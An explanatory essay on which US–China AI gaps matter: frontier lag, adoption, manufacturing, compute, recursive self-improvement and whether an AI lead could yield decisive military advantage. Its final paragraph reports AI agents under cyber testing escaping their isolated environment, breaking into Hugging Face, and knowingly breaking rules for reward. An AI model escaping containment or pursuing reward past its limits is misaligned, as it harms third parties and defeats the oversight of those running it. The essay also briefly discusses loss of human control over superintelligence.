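# Which US–China AI Gap Matters: Beliefs About AGI, Decisive Advantage and Diffusion

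## Which US–China gaps in AI could matter?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Both governments expect AI to add to their economic and military strength. American strategists of almost every school want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about what being ahead means.

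In late 2026, the same facts support opposite conclusions about which country is ahead. The best American models lead the best Chinese ones by roughly half a year. The research organization Epoch AI estimated the difference between two recent leading models at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 27). Meanwhile, Chinese industry is automating on a scale that no other country matches. Its factories took 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap*.

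A reader who believes that the first country to build human-level AI will soon be out of its rivals' reach may conclude that the United States is winning, since half a year's lead would then matter a great deal and robots would matter little. Another reader may conclude from the same figures that the United States is losing, because AI will take decades to spread through farms, factories and offices, and a country that gets a nearly equal model six months late has lost almost nothing. JPMorgan Chase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes this split between the two governments, with Washington betting on frontier capability, meaning the most advanced models, and Beijing on adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems.

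### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from a small literature on the long-run future of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster says which one applies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes systems that can automate most tasks humans perform, which taken literally includes nursing and plumbing. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. Segal calls it hypothetical but says it could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving at a predictable rate as builders add data and computing power. He notes that other researchers are more skeptical.

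Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did most to establish the term, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years. People debating policy use a looser scale, in which a short or fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one lasts many years.

Bostrom's book is also the source of the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Amadori and colleagues use it in nearly the same sense. They describe a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain such an advantage, allowing it to neutralize every rival's defenses quickly and with little harm to itself. A country with the world's best hackers, or an economy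 growing twice as fast as China's, would have a large advantage, but not a decisive one if China could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

A general-purpose technology, finally, is one that improves most industries over decades. Electricity is the standard example, and steam power another.

### What "diffusion" means

In the economic sense, diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has done the most to bring this sense into the debate on China. His thesis, "Diffusion Matters More Than Invention," is the subtitle of *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding 2024). *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth 2026) gives Ding's definition of diffusion as the widespread adoption of new technologies.

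Other writers also use "diffusion" for sales to foreign countries. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, lists both rapid adoption across the domestic economy and aggressive exports of Chinese technology under China's "broader diffusion". A country can achieve one without the other. Chinese models can win customers on several continents while rural Chinese hospitals still keep patient records on paper. It is clearer to call the foreign part "spread abroad" and to keep "diffusion" for adoption inside an economy.

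The AI Diffusion Rule makes the confusion worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, issued the rule in January 2025 to limit how many AI chips most countries could buy. It concerned the spread of chips abroad and did nothing to speed or slow the use of AI in American offices or Chinese factories, so a strategist who thinks diffusion in Ding's sense decides the contest could consistently have supported or opposed the rule.

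### Four gaps

The frontier gap is the difference between the best American and the best Chinese AI models. Analysts often measure it in time, by asking how long ago an American model matched the best Chinese model's current score. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, using benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) from five fields. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI compares only publicly released models, so its estimates leave out any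 stronger systems that laboratories keep for their own use.

Comparisons of raw scores are far less steady. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models 3 percent behind, based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best American one 65, a shortfall of 28 percent. The two tests measure different things, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models somewhat.

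Rankings also depend on when they are taken. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, which prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By mid-September the model had dropped to ninth behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). For anyone who cares which country reaches a milestone first, estimates of the gap in months are a better guide than rankings, since they at least measure time.

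The adoption gap is the difference in how widely and how well people and organizations in the two countries use AI. Surveys disagree about which country leads, though many commentators assume China does. Asia Times wrote in June 2026 that "America is building AI; China is deploying it." *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares two surveys. A July 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83 percent of Chinese organizations were using generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. Microsoft's November 2025 figures put the United States ahead, with 26.3 percent of working-age Americans using AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese.

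A third estimate shows how much adoption figures depend on the question and on who answers it. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample of American businesses, found that only 17 to 20 percent used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. A November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval Politika summarized in Russian, contradicts the usual view by crediting the United States with the lead in adoption, partly because American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones. Of the four gaps, this one has the weakest evidence, and even which country leads is in dispute.

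There is no such doubt about the manufacturing gap, the difference in capacity to make physical goods, including robots, drones and other machines that AI may eventually run. China's share of new industrial robots rose from 51.1 percent in 2023 to 54 percent in 2024, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China installs them at nine times the American rate. Many industrial robots only repeat a fixed motion and need no modern AI. These figures therefore measure how ready Chinese industry is to put AI into physical production, and are weak evidence of how much AI it already uses there.

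The last gap is in share of the world market for AI models, chips and cloud services. The handiest recent figure covers only the United States. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different companies' models, went to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of these models were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren 2026) takes the figure from a congressional report, which also found that American models can cost up to thirty times as much per unit of text. OpenRouter carries only part of the traffic, and its billing records don't cover companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines.

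Revenue gives a very different picture. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Neither number is a world share, and which is more useful depends on whether market share is supposed to bring money or influence over the countries that come to rely on the product.

### Chips and export controls

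AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies link thousands of them in data centers to train a model, by adjusting its parameters on data until it performs well, and then to run it for customers. The United States has far more of this computing power, or compute, than China, though estimates differ in what they count. Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70 percent of global compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent. 80,000 Hours estimates the American advantage at sixteen to one.

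An export control requires sellers to get government permission, usually a license, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers. BIS sorts AI chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), a score that rises with the number of calculations a chip can do per second and the precision of each calculation. Controls on sales do not automatically cover rentals. Chinese companies have rented time on advanced chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules on that practice in autumn 2026.

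Compute is an input to the four gaps, not a fifth gap. So are talent, data and electricity, which people often cite as signs that China is catching up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a ChinaTalk essay of December 2026, Qian objects to bundling such inputs with AI's economic effects and treating the whole as one race. She notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. A chip shortage affects more than the frontier, however, because a company that cannot buy enough chips will have trouble both training its next model and serving its existing customers, at home or abroad.

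### When each gap dominates

American strategists disagree about which US–China gap in AI matters most, and the answer depends on how AI develops. The frontier gap matters more than the gaps in adoption, manufacturing and market share combined if takeoff is short and the first country through it gains a decisive strategic advantage. If AI instead spreads as an ordinary general-purpose technology, those other gaps matter more.

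How much a lead in AI matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If China trails by seven months, Epoch AI's average, the United States would be more than halfway through a one-year takeoff before China began, and China's factories and foreign customers could not make up the difference in the remaining months. In a ten-year takeoff, seven months is only about 6 percent of the total time. This calculation assumes that the lead stays constant, which is disputed because AI that does AI research might widen it.

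A strategist's beliefs about AGI and diffusion also determine which news should change their mind. Someone who expects a short takeoff and a decisive prize had good reason to worry about Kimi K3 in July 2026 and to feel relieved by November. Someone who expects slow diffusion had little reason to react either time, and would have learned more from a reliable survey of AI use in Chinese factories, if one existed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* takes the diffusion side and argues that benchmark leads "flip monthly" and confer no durable advantage. "Flip monthly" is a fair description of rival companies, but on Epoch AI's index the lead between the two countries did not flip from 2023 to the end of 2025. The argument therefore has to rest on the claim that the lead is worth little.

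"Short takeoff" and "decisive prize" are separate beliefs, although people tend to hold or reject them together. AI could go from human level to far beyond it within a year while missile submarines stayed hidden and new factories still took years to build. The leader would then have a profitable and perhaps dangerous advantage until the follower built similar systems, after which the country better able to use them would pull ahead. The frontier gap would matter a good deal for a while, and manufacturing and adoption would matter for longer. The experts whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "replacement doctrine" hold a similar view of the prize. Some of them expect AI to replace people in nearly all work but deny that it will let one country prevail militarily over all the others.

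Conversely, takeoff could last a decade and still produce a decisive advantage for whoever was far enough ahead at the end. A lead of a few months in any one year would then be weak evidence of who would gain that advantage. It would be more useful to watch which country could keep funding and supplying the largest training efforts year after year. That depends on chips, power and revenue from customers, so market share and manufacturing would matter because they sustain frontier training.

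All of this assumes that the country that builds the strongest AI can control it. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from an "extinction doctrine," whose adherents expect people to lose control of superintelligence. If those adherents are right, going through a short takeoff first would give the United States no advantage over China.

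## Would a lead of a few months grow, or would the follower catch up?

A lead that stays at seven months is a modest advantage, but many American strategists expect the US lead to grow much larger because they expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

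The argument that one country's lead over a rival would grow has three premises: AI comes to do most of the research that improves AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and the rival can't copy the improvements before the leader is too far ahead to catch.

Aschenbrenner (2024) made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published after leaving OpenAI. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected hundreds of millions of automated researchers to follow. Algorithmic progress had been reducing the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. He thought the automated researchers could fit a decade of this progress, a 100,000-fold gain, into one year. Amadori and colleagues quote his conclusion that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The case for a race depends heavily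 on this premise of acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they acknowledge that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has reason to think both AGI and a decisive advantage are close.

### When does progress speed itself up?

Feedback alone doesn't produce explosive progress. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design the next chips, yet keeping up the pace of progress in chips has taken more and more researchers, because people find the easy ideas first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out the same pattern in agriculture and drug development.

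In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case in which AI can already do all AI research, the number of chips stays fixed, and every gain comes from better software. A more efficient model needs fewer chips per copy, so the same data center can run more automated researchers, which then look for the next gain.

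Whether this speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Ignoring the work that researchers duplicate when many of them work at once, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With r = 1.5, doubling total research lets the same chips run 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70 percent of the time. With r = 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6 times, and each doubling takes about 23 percent longer than the one before.

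Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback was strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A six-month lead would then equal about five years of progress at today's pace.

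That estimate is uncertain because it comes from limited data on a period when people, rather than AI, did the research. Chan and colleagues include the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the two papers are not independent support for each other.

The simplest models also have a mathematical weakness, because any r above 1 sends capability to infinity on a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on treating progress as continuous. Real feedback comes in steps, because each improved system has to be built before it can help build the next. If each step takes at least some minimum time, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity on any date. The paper also notes that the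 standard model is about efficiency, so it describes a fast-growing number of equally good researchers and leaves out any improvement in their ability.

The value of a lead also depends on how long one trip around the loop takes. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A company that is six months ahead and needs three months per generation can build two more generations before its rival reaches the leader's current level. If it can cut the cycle to one month, perhaps by repeatedly improving an existing model, it can build six. Ord, who is wary of the whole enterprise, agrees with Aschenbrenner that self-improving AI would widen a lead of a few months and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

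### What a six-month lag amounts to

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader's score is then always 2^(L/d) times the follower's. Epoch AI's estimates of the Chinese lag between 2023 and 2025 ranged from four to fourteen months, so the outer columns below use those two lags.

| Capability doubles every | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 14 months |
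| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times | 16,384 times |

The current doubling time is near the middle row. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software and research tasks that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" has doubled every four to seven months, so a leader seven months ahead would have a time horizon 2 to 3.4 times as long as the follower's. Aschenbrenner's scenario lies beyond the bottom row. In it, algorithmic efficiency grows 100,000-fold in a year, doubling about every three weeks, and a follower six months behind would have algorithms roughly 300 times less efficient than the leader's.

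These ratios are easy to misread. If one model can handle ten-hour tasks and another only three-hour tasks, a user who is good at splitting up work may get nearly as much from the weaker one. The ratio also depends on the choice of units. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of Epoch AI's index, so a one-point lead on the index becomes a 2.7-fold lead in capability. These ratios also don't measure what the leader could do to its rival, which depends on weapons, industry and defenses as well as software.

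The formula also assumes that the lag is constant, and the debate often confuses a lead that grows as a ratio with one that grows in months. Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that once AI does the research, any gap can only widen. That is true of the ratio whenever the doubling time is falling, but it doesn't follow for the gap in months. If two countries have the same chips and methods but one is six months behind, the leader will be first to cross the threshold where AI speeds up research, and will pull away. Six months later the follower will cross it and go through the same acceleration, so it will still be six months behind, though six months might matter enormously when the acceleration is steepest.

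The delay itself grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same level of capability. The follower might be slower because it has fewer chips, or because it relied on copying and can no longer do so.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The evidence for the first premise has grown quickly. At Anthropic, whose AI model is called Claude, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that it had passed 90 percent by November. Anthropic also grades its research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed the work with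 only high-level human supervision. For more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least did large chunks under close direction while people made the decisions and put the pieces together.

This is good evidence that AI does more of the work, but weaker evidence that the work goes faster. Coding was only one of the limits on AI research. The 26 percent is a share of work, not of progress, and companies presumably start by handing over the tasks they can most easily check. OpenAI's research organization now uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, but that measures input, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is useful. Each company also chooses its own measures and when to publish them. The most informative number may be one of Anthropic's less flattering ones, which is that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. This suggests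 that the slowest step is now often human.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of speed comes from METR. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR found AI systems inside Anthropic were probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. That would be a real acceleration, but only on the kind of task where progress is easiest to measure. Anthropic hasn't claimed more than this for its research as a whole. It has announced that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies it did not think it had done so yet.

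AI still does badly at the research tasks that call for judgment, though it is improving there too. In an Anthropic test of decisions about what to try next, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and a model called Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a leading conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

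Informed people read this record very differently. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had "reluctantly" come to think it more than 60 percent likely that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes some observers who take the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, perhaps with a rapid acceleration, and others who see a "mundane extension of existing software tools." In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of past predictions, gave 8 percent.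 Those forecasts predate nearly all of the evidence above, and the forecasters might well give higher numbers now.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to answer this with current data. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
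- the gain in research effort from a one-point rise in capability on Epoch AI's index, which they call almost unmeasured
- the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is greater than 1. The two known numbers multiply to 6.5, so for that to happen, a one-point gain on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

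They then make a rough estimate of the actual figure. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15. The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true number lower still. If the real gain was twofold, the number is a little over 4 percent.

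The paper's result is less certain than it sounds. The value of 1 for the return to research comes from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. Using that figure and changing nothing else roughly doubles the return to research and cuts the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, so Anthropic's 9 percent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. The paper says that the loop seems to be strengthening and that a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future can't be ruled out. Its calculation is better evidence that this acceleration hasn't started than of how far away it is.

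*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that older models treat research as just a quantity of effort. If that were right, enough first-year computer science students could do the work of the best researcher at OpenAI, and enough copies of a weak AI could do the work of a strong one. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it gets out of each chip on those tasks. Neither is enough alone. If AI only becomes more efficient, progress is eventually limited by the tasks that people still have to do. If it only becomes more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

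Each kind of improvement therefore has its own r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for each extends below 1. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the plausible range, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of runs. That figure isn't a forecast, because he acknowledges leaving out the compute needed to train models and run experiments, and either could stop the process. The most useful result is that much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

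Compute for experiments may be the largest missing obstacle. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion from software alone is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say there is too little evidence to tell whether they must. Researchers can sometimes predict the behavior of large models from very small ones, but they may not be able to do so reliably for every new idea at the frontier.

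### Can the follower copy in time?

Even with a strong feedback loop, the US lead would be temporary if China could copy each advance. The record so far favors the copiers. Anthropic predicted in an investor pitch, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." By late 2026 Chinese companies hadn't caught up with the frontier, but they weren't falling further behind.

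Estimates of the lag stayed between six and eight months from April to November 2026. Over part of the same period, the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter. If automation had already started to lengthen the lead, we would expect the lag estimates to be rising. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because the estimates use different methods and the changes are smaller than their likely errors. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, where a runaway lead would first appear.

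Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that technological leads in AI disappear within months. He mainly cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two in thirteen months. But a gap in scores can shrink while the gap in time stays the same. On a test where the leader has 98 percent and can hardly improve, a follower who is still half a year behind may score 96. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months over roughly the same period, which suggests that something like this happened. Abiri is right that rivals soon matched individual American models, but it doesn't follow that they drew level with the United States.

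One way followers keep up is distillation, in which a company buys access to the leader's model, sends it a great many problems, and trains its own model on the answers. The company gets examples of good work without having to find out how to produce them. But a follower can only distill a model it can use, and the leading companies use their strongest models internally first. If an American company keeps a model to itself for four months and a Chinese company needs three more to distill it, the follower will stay seven months behind for as long as those two delays last, however fast the leader improves.

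The leader controls the first delay. A company that expected an intelligence explosion could stop releasing its best models, so followers could not distill them. The company would lose revenue and probably some investors, just when it needed money for chips. Followers could also still distill its last public model and continue from there on their own.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, helps a rival catch up faster than stealing research secrets, because the thief gets a model that is already trained. Secrets, however, can improve every later model. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. That period is over, but it is hard to say whether he was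 right, since a successful theft might never become public. His argument that a lead of a few months could be decisive also depends on preventing such theft, because the lead can't be decisive if the rival has the same files. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

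Publishing a model's weights removes the delay for that model, since anyone can download it. This currently gives China limited help in catching up with the American frontier, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so both Chinese and American developers can build on them. This keeps a group of followers close together, about seven months behind the frontier.

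### What copying cannot supply

None of these methods gives the follower more chips, though that may matter less in ordinary times than in an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute for the final training of models and 90 percent for experiments. A company that learns which experiment worked can skip many of those that didn't. This would help explain how Chinese companies have stayed within seven months of American ones with a small fraction of the compute.

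Once AI does the research, the number of researchers a developer has depends on how many chips it has. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much compute to run as today's systems. A follower with an identical model and a sixteenth of the chips, which is 80,000 Hours' estimate of China's share relative to the United States, would have a sixteenth as many researchers.

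A follower with a sixteenth as many researchers wouldn't necessarily be sixteen times slower, because large numbers of researchers duplicate each other's work. If, for illustration, four times as many researchers only doubled the pace, sixteen times as many would quadruple it. In that case, if the follower stole the leader's best model on New Year's Day and both sides worked at a steady pace, by the end of the year it would have got only as far as the leader had by the end of March, and would be nine months behind again. To keep up, it would have to steal repeatedly, and more and more often if the leader's work were accelerating. This difference in pace could make a lead grow in months as well as in ratio, and it makes the sale of American chips to China more important.

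National totals may exaggerate the American advantage because no single American company owns all of the American chips. On Segal's figures, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, so if five American companies divided the American share equally, each would have as much as all of China. If the Chinese government then put most of the country's chips into one project, that project could compete with any one of those companies, at least until they merged their efforts or Washington forced them to. This would be much harder on 80,000 Hours' estimate of sixteen to one, which would give each of the five about three times as much computing power as all of China.

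## Would a large lead give decisive power over a rival?

Even with a lead of a year or two, the United States would still have to turn better AI into power over a country with nuclear weapons, the world's largest manufacturing sector and many AI researchers of its own. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think that it could. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they compare a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and call its position a strategic monopoly. They also describe a lesser advantage, subnuclear dominance, in which the leader would win any conflict that stayed below nuclear war. This would give the United States much less power, because a rival that could still destroy American cities could refuse the demands that mattered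 most to it.

People also disagree about how far ahead the leader would have to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide AI capability into numbered levels. They say advocates of racing seem to assume that whoever reaches some level N can dominate everyone at level N − 1. Dominance may instead require a gap of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15. In that case, very advanced AI could overwhelm a country that had only 2026 AI, but not one a few months behind the leader.

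### Could it defeat a nuclear second strike?

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He starts from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

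His arithmetic is more convincing for long leads than for short ones. If military technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, a two-year lead would equal twenty years of normal progress, but China's recent seven-month lag would equal less than six. For seven months to equal twenty years, progress would have to be about 34 times faster than normal. The coalition also had its better weapons in the field after decades of procurement, whereas a lead in AI would at first provide better designs rather than deployed weapons.

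Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A country deters nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after being hit, usually on submarines and mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat even this deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could infiltrate and sabotage the rest of the arsenal. Robot factories could then build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

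Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives a more careful list of what a disarming strike would need. The attacker would have to locate submarines and mobile missiles, guide its own missiles precisely enough to keep civilian deaths low, and shoot down whatever the victim managed to launch. Pimpale thinks such a strike becomes feasible if AI speeds up military research and makes large space infrastructure, such as constellations of surveillance satellites, much cheaper. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) concludes that a large AI lead could change the balance that has limited war between great powers since the late 1950s.

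A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of a hypothetical rival's 400 warheads, 20 would survive, and if missile defenses stopped 90 percent of those, two would get through. Losing two cities might be more than any president would accept. If the strike and the defenses were 80 and 70 percent effective instead, 24 warheads would get through. No country could rehearse the whole operation, so leaders would be risking their own cities on an estimate of those percentages.

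The targeted country would also have time to respond. If it saw the satellites and interceptors going up, it could build more warheads and decoys, or keep its missiles ready to launch on warning. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI's ability to give a country total dominance will stay limited as long as nuclear-armed states keep a secure second strike.

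The usual reply is that nobody can know what a superintelligence might invent. Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to call disarmament impossible, but it gives a government no basis for planning a nuclear war. A leader with automated factories and several years without a serious competitor might build what Pimpale describes. After one year, it would more likely have designs and prototypes and face a frightened opponent.

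The opponent's fear would be dangerous even if the designs never worked. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states that doubt their second strike to be more likely than those that trust it to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about warning signs. A country that thinks a rival may be able to find its submarines has to treat ambiguous signals as a possible attack. American talk of a coming decisive advantage could therefore make nuclear war more likely years before the United States had one.

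### The cyber lead of 2026

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, first of all through hacking, because it needs no factories and the first superintelligent systems might shut down an opponent's forces even before their owner had deployed them widely. Nobody has superintelligence, but in 2026 the United States did lead in cyber capability, which has obvious military uses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in July that American models had passed thresholds of cyber capability months before Chinese open-weight models.

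That lead did not last. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level, criminals, small states and network defenders all have the capability. American companies could stay ahead by passing the next threshold first, but they would hold each new capability alone for only a few months. How much such a short lead matters depends on whether anyone can do something irreversible with a capability in that time.

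There are good reasons to doubt that a large lead would give decisive power over a rival. Much of a hacker's advantage comes from knowing about weaknesses that the defender doesn't. Using a weakness tends to reveal it, and a government that threatens to use one invites the other side to look for it. This makes secret access to a computer network a poor basis for threats, unlike missiles, which a country can display without making them less useful. Rendall and colleagues raise a worse possibility, in which one side enters a confrontation without knowing that the other has already compromised its systems. Both governments may then expect to win, which makes war more likely.

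A successful attack may still bring little lasting advantage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. If Washington used its AI lead against the Chinese military in 2026, this had no visible effect on the balance between the two countries.

A government hoping to use AI systems against a rival would need to be confident that they would attack only the targets it chose. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their supposedly isolated environment and, without anyone intending it, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems already break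 rules knowingly in pursuit of a reward.

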